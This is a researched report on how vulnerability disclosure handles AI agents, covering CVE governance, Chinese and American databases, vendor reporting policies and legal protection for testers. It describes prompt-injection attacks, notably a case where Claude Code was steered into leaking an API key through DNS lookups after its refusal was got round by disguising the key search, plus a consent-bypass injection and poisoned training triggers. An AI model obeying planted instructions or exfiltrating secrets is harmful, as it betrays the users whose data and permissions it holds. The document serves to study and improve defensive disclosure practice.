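# Vulnerability disclosure for AI agents amid geopolitical rivalry

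## How vulnerability disclosure works and what makes it trustworthy

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that lets someone break its security, for example by reading another person's files. Vulnerability disclosure is the process by which people who find these weaknesses report them, vendors fix them and the public learns about them. Since the late 1980s, a small set of institutions has developed to handle the reports. They give each vulnerability a number, rate its severity and publish notices that explain what users should do. Governments fund or run most of these institutions.

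Those institutions now have to deal with AI agents while the governments behind them compete over AI. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or sending messages, with a user's permissions. In July 2026 NVDB, a Chinese government vulnerability platform, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, the coding agent of the American company Anthropic, and told users to uninstall or upgrade it (CBS News, *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*, 2026). A backdoor is a hidden means of access or control that someone built in on purpose.

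A programmer in Jakarta who uses Claude Code at work then has to decide what to do about the warning. It may be true, but the ministry behind it belongs to a government with its own AI companies to promote, and the programmer probably has neither the time nor the tools to inspect the software. The problem would be the same if an American agency warned about a Chinese AI agent. Upgrading takes so little effort that the programmer might do it without believing the warning. Advising a whole company to drop the tool is a more serious step, and before taking it, it helps to know what normally supports a security warning.

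### An ordinary vulnerability, from report to patch

Much of the vocabulary of vulnerability disclosure comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* defines coordinated disclosure as gathering information from finders, sharing it among the parties who need it, and then telling the public about the vulnerability and its remedy. In practice, the vendor is told first and the public later, usually once a fix exists. The delay gives the vendor time to prepare a fix before publication alerts attackers, and the eventual publication informs users and gives the vendor a reason to hurry.

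CERT/CC also names the roles. The finder identifies the vulnerability, and the reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor. The vendor made or maintains the product, and the deployer has to install the patch. A coordinator, where there is one, helps the others work together.

An ordinary case from 2025 shows how disclosure works. SmarterTools sells SmarterMail, an email server that web hosting companies use. Chua Meng Han, of the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies in Singapore, found that anyone could upload any file to any location on a SmarterMail server without logging in. An attacker could use this flaw to upload a malicious program and run it with the mail service's privileges (The Hacker News, 2025).

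The coordinator was the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), acting as a computer emergency response team (CERT). A CERT coordinates reports for a country or sector and issues advisories, which are public notices that describe a vulnerability, the affected versions and what users should do. CSA's *Vulnerability in SmarterTools Software* (2025) is typical. In a few short paragraphs, it lists the affected builds, tells administrators to install Build 9413, credits the finder and thanks the vendor for cooperating.

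CSA published that advisory on 29 December 2025, but it had reserved a number for the vulnerability on 19 June, according to the entry in the public list of vulnerabilities, CVE Program's *CVE-2025-52691* (2025). SmarterTools released the fix on 9 October, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *SmarterTools security advisory (AV25-866)* (2025). The embargo, the period in which a few parties know of a vulnerability and keep it from the public, lasted about six months if the report came in around the time CSA reserved the number. The June date may not be a reliable guide, because organisations sometimes reserve numbers ahead of need.

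The fix was available for the last 81 of those days, but no advisory explained why it mattered. Delaying the advisory can give customers time to upgrade before attackers know where to look. But anyone can compare the old and new builds to work out what changed, and an administrator who sees only a routine update may put it off.

The number comes from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a US-funded list that gives each publicly known vulnerability one identifier so that people in different countries can be sure they are discussing the same one. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are organisations that may assign these identifiers within an agreed scope. They include vendors, open-source projects, national response teams and bug bounty companies, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). CSA is a CNA, so it could assign the identifier and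 write the record itself.

CSA also gave the flaw a severity score using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 based on a fixed set of questions about an attack. These cover whether the attacker can strike over a network, whether the attack requires an account or a victim who clicks on something, and how much damage follows. The SmarterMail flaw got the worst answer to every question, so it scored 10. Although the questions are fixed, the Dutch advisory on the same identifier, from NCSC (2025), listed a score of 6.9, "medium", while sending readers to Singapore's advisory for the details. An administrator who prioritized work by the Dutch score would have reached SmarterMail later than one who used Singapore's.

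The record then passed to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST. NVD adds scores and product data to CVE records. Its *CVE-2025-52691* adds a machine-readable line covering every SmarterMail version before Build 9413. Scanning software can match that line against the programs on a company's servers, which is how many deployers learn that they are affected.

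The Hacker News noted that the Singaporean advisory made no mention of attacks, but four weeks later, on 26 January 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added SmarterMail to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a running list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Listings are based on "evidence of active exploitation", according to a notice in Cal Poly's *US CERT Current Activity* (2026). Federal agencies had until 16 February to act. Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, the deadline now depends on whether a vulnerability is listed, whether the machine is exposed, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives them. The shortest deadline is three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction*.

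The fix was 109 days old by the day of the listing. Although the finder, vendor and coordinator had all done their jobs, attackers still found servers whose owners had not upgraded.

Coordination can also fail earlier. Copy Fail, a Linux kernel vulnerability that lets an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it, was reported to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. According to the timeline in Centripetal's *CVE-2026-31431*, developers committed patches on 1 April, the public learned of the vulnerability on 29 April, and CISA listed it as exploited two days later. Most people get Linux from distributions, the projects and companies that package it, so a kernel patch does not protect them until their distribution ships it. On the oss-sec mailing list, one participant blamed the reporters for skipping the agreed process, but also criticized the process itself as "so opaque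 and seemingly hostile". The kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked in reply whether it was hostile only to distributions that do not follow the stable kernel releases. Disclosure depends on goodwill between people who have no obligations to each other, and it can break down, as it did here, without rival governments being involved.

### What an AI agent adds

The SmarterMail vulnerability was a mistake in code, and a new build removed it. Agents have mistakes in code too, but they are also open to prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user.

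Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that a stranger has described on a public web page. The stranger has also added a line at the bottom of the page, in white text on a white background, telling the agent to copy the programmer's saved passwords to a certain address. The programmer never sees the line, but the agent reads it and may follow it.

What happens next depends on the agent's permissions. A chatbot that can only write text might produce a strange answer, but an agent that can open files and use the network can send the passwords. The agent runs under the programmer's account, so its actions look like the programmer's own and the attacker does not have to get past a login. For the same reason, an agent's vendor, or anyone who gains control of the vendor's systems, is unusually well placed to reach a user's private material. This makes a claim that a rival country's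 agent contains a backdoor hard to dismiss, even when the evidence is thin.

It is not obvious whether the stranger's trick counts as a vulnerability. The CVE rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. That seems to fit the stolen passwords, but it fits less well when an agent misbehaves without an attacker. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader word "flaw" for any conditions or behaviour that break a system's safety or security policy, or cause other undesirable effects.

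### China's three databases

NVDB, the Chinese platform that warned about Claude Code, is easy to confuse with two others. CBS News gave its English name as China's National Vulnerability Database, which is nearly the same as the names of another Chinese body and the American database. *Red Vulns Rising*, an overview by the security company Bitsight, counts two Chinese national databases, neither of which is NVDB.

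| Database | Who runs it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| NVDB | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Receives the reports that Chinese regulations require of companies |
| CNVD | CNCERT, the national CERT | Collects voluntary reports, warns defenders and publishes vulnerabilities |
| CNNVD | An evaluation centre under the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service | Publishes a catalogue and takes in vulnerabilities from partner companies |

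NVDB is the newest. SESEC reports that the industry ministry opened it on 1 September 2021, together with rules that give companies two days to submit a vulnerability in their products. The fullest account in English is *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. NVDB did not publish vulnerabilities when the study was written, but it was posting public warnings by July 2026, so the study may be outdated on that point.

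The distinction matters because a warning from an industry regulator differs from one issued by an intelligence service. It should offer only limited reassurance, though, because the rules require NVDB to pass what it receives to the police ministry and to CNCERT. CNCERT in turn shares reports through its database with partner organisations, which Cary and Del Rosso found to include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security.

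### Six tests of trustworthiness

Users cannot see inside a ministry or an agency, so they have to base their trust on what it does. The most important tests are whether it issues accurate warnings that outsiders can check, treats vendors equally, keeps vulnerabilities secret until a patch is available, acts quickly, and maintains its service without interruption. Users can judge accuracy and checkability from a single warning, but they can judge the rest only over years.

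A notice is accurate if it correctly states the affected versions, the possible harm and the severity. A state could make a notice inaccurate by exaggerating a weakness in a rival's product or playing one down in its own. The word "backdoor" is easy to misuse in this way because using it means making a claim about intent. A tool that sends a user's location to its maker might be spying, collecting statistics or looking for customers in countries where the maker does not sell, and the code can look much the same in each case. The CVE rules leave this to judgement, saying only that a CNA "may" treat a product that somebody has modified to become malicious as a vulnerability.

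Plain neglect also produces bad records. In September 2026 CISA published a white paper that sets out four dimensions of quality for CVE data (gHale, 2026, *Change on Horizon for CVE Program*). Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reported that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure improvement.

A state can mislead even if every advisory it publishes is accurate, by warning about flaws in foreign products and keeping quiet about equally serious ones in domestic products. Only someone who studies the whole series of advisories will notice what is missing. This is a failure of equal treatment, and probably the most tempting one for a government in a trade or technology contest. Declarations of neutrality do not help much. Writing as a senior CISA official, Andersen argued in *The Mandate, Mission, and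 Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that CVE data needs "a neutral steward: America's Cyber Defense Agency". CISA may well act neutrally, but the post bases its case on American national defence, so a Chinese reader could reasonably doubt the claim. On the Chinese side, Cary and Del Rosso mention a foreign company that submitted its own vulnerabilities to NVDB and said it received no reports of what others had found in its products, though they call this single account anecdotal.

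Keeping a vulnerability secret until it is patched protects users only if everyone told about it early is working to defend them. That condition is broken when a state passes early reports to its own hackers. Cary and Del Rosso think that vulnerabilities reaching the Ministry of State Security "are almost certainly evaluated for offensive use". They infer this from who receives the reports and from past conduct, not from an observed attack, but the inference is reasonable. American rules do not force companies to report to the government in the same way. Still, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison, 2026) notes that the NSA was among CISA's partners when it issued guidance in July 2026 on how to run a disclosure programme, and the NSA's work includes spying as well as defence.

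A state could run a vulnerability database that is fast on average but slow to list the vulnerabilities its spies want to use. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found that China's database, CNNVD, took an average of 13 days to list a vulnerability after its first disclosure, while the American NVD took 33. But Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* examined 300 vulnerabilities, chosen for unusual delays or for links to Chinese hacking groups, and concluded that the ministry had probably held back some dangerous ones while it considered using them. Because the sample was chosen this way, it cannot show how common the practice was.

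The American delays come from an excessive workload. NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that it could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024 even though it processed a record of nearly 42,000 entries in 2025. Since April 2026 it has promptly added details only to entries it considers a priority. Deployers waiting for product data face the same problem whether an agency is overworked or delaying on purpose.

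A disclosure process must be checkable so that outsiders can apply the other tests. The SmarterMail record meets this test well. It names the builds, the finder and the fix, and links to working exploit code, while the NVD page keeps a dated log of changes. A government can undermine checking by withholding the technical details others need to reproduce a finding, restricting access, or altering past records. In 2023 only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number could use NVDB, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time. In a follow-up to its 2017 work, Recorded Future found that CNNVD had changed its original publication dates, which the company interpreted as an attempt to hide the delays. Outsiders can't check a report during an embargo without breaking the embargo, but they can fairly expect a full set of dates and details afterwards.

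One test is continuity, and the United States has come closest to failing it in public. A contracting failure in 2025 put the CVE list in doubt, and *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal to write CISA's role into law. A hostile government could cut off a rival's users on purpose. A service can also publish far less while its website stays up. CNVD's database for industrial control systems, the equipment that runs factories and power plants, published a few hundred vulnerabilities a year from 2018 to 2020. It published ten in 2022, the first full year of China's mandatory reporting rules.

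## Which flaws in AI agents can be reported, and to whom

Somebody has to accept a report of a flaw in an AI agent before anyone can score the flaw, fix it or warn the public. The SmarterMail flaw was clearly reportable because it let a stranger put any file on a mail server, which is a break-in. Flaws in agents vary more, and include ordinary bugs, prompt injections that cross a permission boundary, and bad behaviour that crosses no clear boundary.

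Ordinary bugs are mistakes in the software around the model. An agent opens files, stores logins and connects to servers, and its developers make the same errors as other developers. For instance, many AI projects have saved their models as pickle files, a Python format that can contain code that runs when the file is loaded, so anyone who loads a doctored model runs the attacker's code. Vendors with a reporting channel, CERTs and the CVE list all accept bugs like this, much as they do for software without AI.

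A prompt injection crosses a permission boundary when planted text gets the agent to do something its user or vendor has not allowed, such as sending a file to a stranger without asking the user. Most vendors that mention prompt injection in their policies accept reports of it, and it can get a CVE identifier.

Bad behaviour that doesn't clearly cross a security boundary is the hardest to report. A user may talk a model into explaining how to make a weapon, which researchers call a jailbreak. An agent may invent a court case, or delete a folder it had permission to delete. These failures can do more harm than a leaked password, but no attacker has gained access to anything, and few vendors treat them as security flaws.

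### What the CVE rules count as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as conditions or behaviour that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". Many flaws in agents qualify under the part about policy. If a coding agent normally asks for approval before it runs a command, that requirement is a security policy. A trick that gets the agent to run a command without approval fits the definition, whether it exploits a programming error or uses instructions written in English.

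Several rules make it hard to reject a report merely because it concerns AI. A CNA must not decide whether to assign a number based solely on the type of technology, and the rules give artificial intelligence as an example. It should count default settings as vulnerabilities when they behave in ways users would not expect or allow direct attack. If it still can't decide after an honest effort, it should assign a number so that people can at least discuss the problem under one name.

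Other rules exclude most jailbreaks. Behaviour without a security impact should not count as a vulnerability, and neither should the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect" ways of detecting or limiting attacks. Safety training seems to fit that description, since it makes harmful answers rarer without ruling them out. However, the rules make an exception for techniques that are "fundamentally ineffective", and a researcher who thinks safety training is ineffective could try to use that exception.

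Vendors have a good deal of influence over whether a flaw gets a CVE number. Other CNAs should accept a vendor's decision that its product has a vulnerability, but if the vendor denies it, the reporter has to open a dispute. The rules also recommend assigning a number when a flaw could do significant harm or requires action by anyone other than the vendor. Smaller flaws in hosted agents may therefore never become public, because the vendor can fix them on its own servers and users have nothing to install.

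A CVE working group on AI, formed in August 2024 according to the security company Zafran, has been trying to define more precisely which flaws should get CVE numbers. By October 2025 it had drafted a playbook that covered prompt injection and bugs in how programs load models. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models.

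CNAs already assign CVE numbers to some prompt injections. In August 2026 the vulnerability database GCVE listed one in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of add-ons for agents. A crafted prompt could bypass the human consent step and run Python code on the agent's machine. The record describes the flaw as mishandled input to a language model. The standard catalogue of weaknesses has a separate entry for this type, submitted in June 2024, according to the copy that CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, keeps online.

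### The Claude Code DNS flaw

In May 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a clear case of boundary-crossing prompt injection to Anthropic. He explained it in *Claude Code*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Claude Code could read files in a user's project without asking. It asked before running commands, except for an allowlist of commands that its developers had approved in advance.

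Rehberger noticed that Claude Code ran one harmless command, which prints the user's name, without asking for approval. Rehberger searched the program's code for that command, found the whole allowlist, and then asked Claude Code to look for ways to abuse it. Claude Code singled out four commands that contact or look up network addresses: ping, nslookup, host and dig.

These commands can leak data through DNS, the system that turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. When a computer looks up "secret123.example.com", the query reaches a server that the owner of example.com controls, and the owner can read "secret123" in it. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore steal data without having the agent upload a file, by making it look up a name that begins with the data.

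In Rehberger's demonstration, a source file contained instructions for Claude Code to find an API key (a password that a program uses with an online service) and ping an address containing the key. The model refused at first, but Rehberger got past this by disguising the search for the key as a series of text-filtering commands. The model also refused to contact domains known for security testing, but it accepted an ordinary one.

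Rehberger sent the report on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic had a fix by 6 June, in version 1.0.4. GitHub, acting as the CNA, published the identifier CVE-2025-55284 on 16 August (CVE Program, *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration*, 2025). Two days later the flaw appeared in GitHub's advisory database under a second identifier, which OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) links to the first. Spain's national CERT also listed the flaw (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-55284*, 2025).

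Anthropic took 11 days to fix the flaw in Claude Code, and the public record appeared 71 days after that. The delay in publishing is easier to defend than SmarterMail's because Claude Code normally updates itself, and Anthropic had forced everyone on versions before 1.0.24 to upgrade by the time the record appeared. SmarterMail's administrators had to install the new build themselves.

The record attributes the flaw to the allowlist and classifies it as command injection, a familiar type of bug. Rehberger also proposed changing the allowlist, by removing the four commands so that a person has to approve them. GitHub could assign the flaw a number and Anthropic could fix it without first having to stop the model from following planted text. That made the report easy to handle, but it also meant that the next careless permission would expose users again.

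Claude Code already included one such permission. Its tool for fetching web pages treated all of huggingface.co, a site where anyone can publish models, as approved in advance, so the agent could open an attacker's pages there without asking. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* lists the affected versions as 0.2.54 until 2.1.163, a range that begins before the DNS fix and ends long after it.

### What vendors say they will accept

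Anthropic had a channel for receiving the report and people to read it. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined how common such channels are among 264 companies that sell AI products. They drew the companies from lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched company websites and bug bounty platforms for instructions on reporting vulnerabilities. They found 168 policies and traced how the 48 that mentioned AI flaws had changed over time.

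Of the 264 vendors, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, 40% ran bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, and 16% accepted reports without paying. The rest offered little more than an email address. Only 18% of all the vendors addressed AI security in their policies.

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into proactive (17%), silent (44%) and restrictive (39%). Proactive vendors say which AI flaws they want reported. Silent vendors accept vulnerability reports but don't mention AI. They may still accept reports of AI flaws, since a company that wants to hear about data theft will probably want to hear about it when the attacker used a prompt. Of the 103 restrictive vendors, 96 had no reporting channel, rather than a policy of rejecting AI reports.

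Model providers were the least likely to lack a reporting channel (8%), and companies selling data science and machine learning platforms were the most likely (68%). Someone who traces an agent's misbehaviour to a smaller supplier may therefore have nobody to report it to, even though the company behind the model has a well-staffed programme.

The vendors that did address AI accepted reports of some types of flaw much more often than others. The table shows how often their policies placed some common types in or out of scope.

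| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but vendors fairly clearly tend to accept reports of theft, including theft of their own intellectual property, and to hesitate over reports about what a model says. Of the 33 bounty programmes with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

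These counts are probably out of date. The study's data run to August 2025, and at least 20 companies had revised their AI rules in 2024 alone. Mindgard's *Disclosures*, a more recent but narrower tally, lists 156 vulnerabilities that the security company has reported since mid-2025. Vendors accepted 132 of them and have patched 98. Mindgard chooses what to submit and advertises the results, so others who report flaws should not expect the same 85% acceptance rate. Still, about a quarter of the accepted flaws have no confirmed fix.

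### Is some abuse inherent in the product?

Vendors in the study most often said they excluded an AI flaw because nobody had shown a real security impact or because the model was behaving as expected. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. The phrase about inherent abuse in the study's title also comes from Google. It is less dismissive in context, because Google was explaining why it had set up a separate reporting channel for abuse.

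The fullest version of the vendors' argument is NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. NVIDIA asks whether a model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks security, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a CVE identifier to help users fix it. It argues that the answer to both is usually no. It says every model will sometimes misread a hostile input or reveal something about its training data, so a CVE record would only repeat what everyone knows. NVIDIA compares the model to a database that correctly answers a malicious query, where the fault lies with the application that let the query through.

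NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour. A number is useful in this case because users can identify the poisoned file and stop using it.

This argument is mostly right about CVE identifiers. An administrator who read in a CVE record that some model can be jailbroken would not know what to install. The comparison with databases is weaker, because programmers can reliably keep a database from treating a customer's name as a command but have no equally reliable way to keep a language model from treating a web page as an instruction. An application can limit what the agent can do afterwards, as Rehberger proposed, but it can't filter out every malicious sentence.

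By the same argument, vendors have little excuse for refusing reports of jailbreaks. A vendor that can't prevent every jailbreak may still be able to block the one reported to it. Researchers complain that even the vendors who accept reports set the terms themselves. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounties for outputs related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to be admitted to the programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement, accept grading criteria they could not see, and get permission before publishing. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of these companies, but still reports that they dispute how severe jailbreaks are and don't promise to act.

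The reports vendors accept also don't match what goes wrong in public. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 incidents from a public database and found that most incidents concerned harmful content, while vendors concentrated on technical attacks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to vendors, because many of the incidents come from journalists and users, who are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a leaked key. But if the true share of harmful-content incidents is anywhere near that high, many real harms have no obvious place in a system built around vulnerabilities.

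### Flaws that no single vendor can handle

People who report a flaw usually contact one vendor, which works badly when many products share a model or a design mistake. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, handles cases that involve several vendors and has published a list of what makes them difficult, *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*. The list grew out of a 2014–2015 study of internet-connected devices, and CERT/CC later extended it to machine learning, so some entries fit AI only loosely.

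Often neither outsiders nor the developers themselves can see how an AI system works. A vendor may also build another company's model into its product with no means of inspecting it. Many new vendors have never received a vulnerability report, so CERT/CC staff repeat decades-old arguments about disclosure as the vendor moves from something like denial to acceptance. It is also unclear what people in AI expect from disclosure, or even what they mean by "fixing" a flaw.

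In 2023 the institute that houses CERT/CC created an AI Security Incident Response Team. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that the team's leaders presented their first lessons at a security conference little more than six months later. The team and CERT/CC now jointly review reports of AI flaws, including those submitted through FLARE-AI, a public reporting form. When a report warrants it, they contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models, assign CVE identifiers and publish notes for users.

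In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team, said the gap is that people who spot a problem in one model don't check whether other vendors have the same weakness. McIlvenny described checking across platforms mainly as something the link with FLARE-AI will make possible, so it is too early to know how well it works.

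Under the CVE rules, if ten agents include the same faulty library, the flaw gets one identifier that covers all ten. The rules are harder to apply when ten agents share a model and all follow instructions planted in text they read. If developers can use the model securely, each agent that fails to do so needs its own identifier. If no secure way exists, all the agents should share one. The dispute about whether such flaws are inherent therefore determines who is named in the record. NVIDIA's position implies that a secure way usually exists, which puts the fault with the agents' developers.

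Two reports can be duplicates even when their prompts are very different, if both exploit the same weakness. Under the rules, CNAs should consider what developers can fix independently, so the repair matters more than the wording of the attack. GitHub gave the DNS flaw one CVE number because the same overly broad allowlist let all four commands leak data. The Hugging Face permission got its own number because it belonged to a different tool. Duplicates still take time to handle. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Ken Williams of Broadcom described companies that find a vulnerability themselves and then receive the same finding from outsiders months later.

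Daniel Larson of CISA told the same forum that AI tools now find vulnerabilities in abandoned projects and in components where nobody knows who should assign the CVE number. CNAs "of last resort", which act when no other CNA will, then have to decide based on incomplete technical information. A reporter who can't find a vendor can ask CERT/CC to look, but a coordinator can't compel anyone to patch an abandoned project.

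**Intermittent flaws.** A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Five vendors in Piao and colleagues' study excluded flaws that testers could not reproduce, and Meta's policy rules out those that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Engineers who never see a failure can't tell whether they have fixed it, but an attacker who can plant text on a thousand web pages doesn't need the attack to work every time. The CVE rules require only "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, and a count of successes over many attempts, with the exact version and settings, ought to satisfy that.

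Rehberger's tests show how easily a vendor could miss such a flaw. If an engineer had tried to reproduce the DNS attack with a well-known security-testing domain, Claude Code would have refused, and the engineer might have concluded that the report was wrong.

### Legal protection for testers

Testing an agent can look like a crime, because someone who makes a company's agent hand over another customer's data has arguably broken into a computer. Someone who tests jailbreaks may also break the vendor's terms of use and lose their account. Safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow its rules. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other companies, calls it a cornerstone of ordinary vulnerability disclosure and wants the same for AI flaws. Its competitor HackerOne has also campaigned for stronger protection of independent researchers,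 as Cohen and Sherrets explain in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. Both companies would gain business from more testing, but researchers without a legal department also have good reason to want safe harbour.

Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. Some of the 264 vendors had no policy, so roughly one in five offered safe harbour overall. Governments have encouraged more vendors to offer it. CISA wrote in its July 2026 guide that disclosure programmes should let researchers report "without fear of undue legal action or retaliation". Japanese and Dutch agencies co-issued the guide, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

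A vendor can only make promises for itself, so it can't stop a prosecutor, or another company whose systems a test touched, from taking legal action. Agents make this a bigger problem because they work across many services. For example, a realistic test of the Hugging Face flaw would involve placing hostile content on a site that doesn't belong to Anthropic.

Testers in a country that the vendor refuses to serve have the weakest protection. In the study, 38% of the AI-specific policies restrict who can participate, often barring people from certain countries, or people subject to export controls, from taking part or receiving rewards. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so a programmer in Shenzhen who finds a flaw in Claude Code may have broken the company's terms just by running it. A promise that covers only people who follow the rules may then not protect the programmer, and reporting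 the flaw means admitting to the breach.

The CVE rules help a little. A CNA must let people request an identifier without accepting terms that restrict assigning it or publishing the record. If it doesn't, it loses its right to decide first whether to assign one, and the reporter can go to another CNA. This lets the programmer in Shenzhen get the flaw on the public list without joining a bounty programme, but it provides no legal protection. Anyone can also use FLARE-AI to reach CERT/CC, but a Chinese citizen might reasonably hesitate to report there because the Pentagon sponsors the institute that houses CERT/CC. An American who finds a flaw in a Chinese agent may have a similar problem because of NVDB's nationality rule.

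## Who issues CVE identifiers and who controls the list

A programmer in Shenzhen can get a flaw onto the CVE list only if a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) agrees to assign it an identifier. CNAs belong to a hierarchy, and the US government funds the top of it. Whether that should worry users outside the United States depends on how much control each level has over identifiers.

### From sponsor to numbering authority

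The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the CVE Program. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, operates the program under contract. A board of security specialists votes on the rules. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the identifiers, and organisations called roots supervise the CNAs.

| Level | Who | Powers |
|---|---|---|
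| Sponsor | CISA | Pays the operator, has seats on the board and serves as a top-level root |
| Operator | MITRE | Runs the database and website, staffs the secretariat and serves as the other top-level root |
| Board | 24 members in August 2026 | Votes on rules and policies |
| Roots | Google, Red Hat, INCIBE (Spain), JPCERT/CC (Japan) and ENISA (EU), among others | Recruit and supervise CNAs, and hear disputes |
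| CNAs | More than 460 organisations in September 2025 | Assign numbers, and write, correct and reject records |

The CNAs at the bottom of the hierarchy hold most of the day-to-day power over records. Singapore's CSA, for example, did not need MITRE's approval to number the SmarterMail flaw or word its record. A reserved number reveals very little, because the CNA keeps the details to itself until it publishes. The list's sponsor therefore cannot use the list to read about secret vulnerabilities. MITRE does receive details, however, when a reporter has no other CNA to go to and asks MITRE directly for a number.

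CNAs operate in about 40 countries, and the United States has by far the most. The Chinese ones include Huawei, ZTE, Alibaba, Xiaomi and the camera maker Hikvision. These companies assign CVE identifiers to flaws in their own products, as Microsoft does. No Chinese organisation is a root, so they come directly under MITRE.

The CVE Board is also mostly American. According to the attendance list in its minutes for 19 August 2026, three of the 24 members work for CISA, one for NIST and one for MITRE. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub each have a member. Panasonic and a Canadian testing company also have members, but no Chinese organisation does.

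### How to dispute a number

Someone who thinks a record is wrong starts with the CNA that published it. The CNA can correct the record, mark it as disputed or reject it. A rejected number stays on the list with a notice, and nobody uses it again. If the two sides can't agree, the complaint goes to the CNA's root and then to the top-level root. A reporter who was refused a number can appeal the same way.

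In 2023, the open-source project curl, whose data-transfer software is built into a huge number of devices, objected to a CVE identifier that somebody had obtained from MITRE. It covered a bug that curl had fixed four years earlier and did not consider a security problem, but NVD scored it 9.8 out of 10. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, asked MITRE to reject the record. MITRE refused but later marked it as disputed, and NVD cut the score to 3.3. In January 2024 curl became a CNA, which gave Stenberg's team the first say over any future identifiers for its software.

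Curl's maintainers knew the code best, but they could not get the record removed because they did not control it. Becoming a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) solved that problem, but it also gave curl the power to turn down reports that outsiders think are valid. An AI company gets the same power when it becomes a CNA for its own products.

MITRE or CISA decides every final appeal, and no outside body hears further appeals. The programme has been revising its dispute policy, and a new version was nearly final after "community and legal input", according to the minutes for 28 May (CVE Program, 2025). The CVE Board recorded a "robust discussion about dispute policy and transparency" at another meeting.

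### The contract that nearly lapsed

In a letter to board members that became public on 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract to run CVE would expire the next day. The contract was reportedly worth $57.8 million and also covered related work, such as the standard catalogue of weakness types. CISA extended it for 11 months at the last minute.

The minutes of the board's meeting on the afternoon of 16 April refer to a memo earlier that week about a "potential break in service", and one of the meeting's two action items was to review the board's own communications policies (CVE Board). By then some members had already announced that they had set up the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit meant to take over the programme. They said they had been planning it for a year because they thought it unsafe for the whole world to rely on a list with one government sponsor. One of them, Kent Landfield,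 was still on the board in August 2026, alongside officials from CISA, the agency the foundation wanted to replace as steward.

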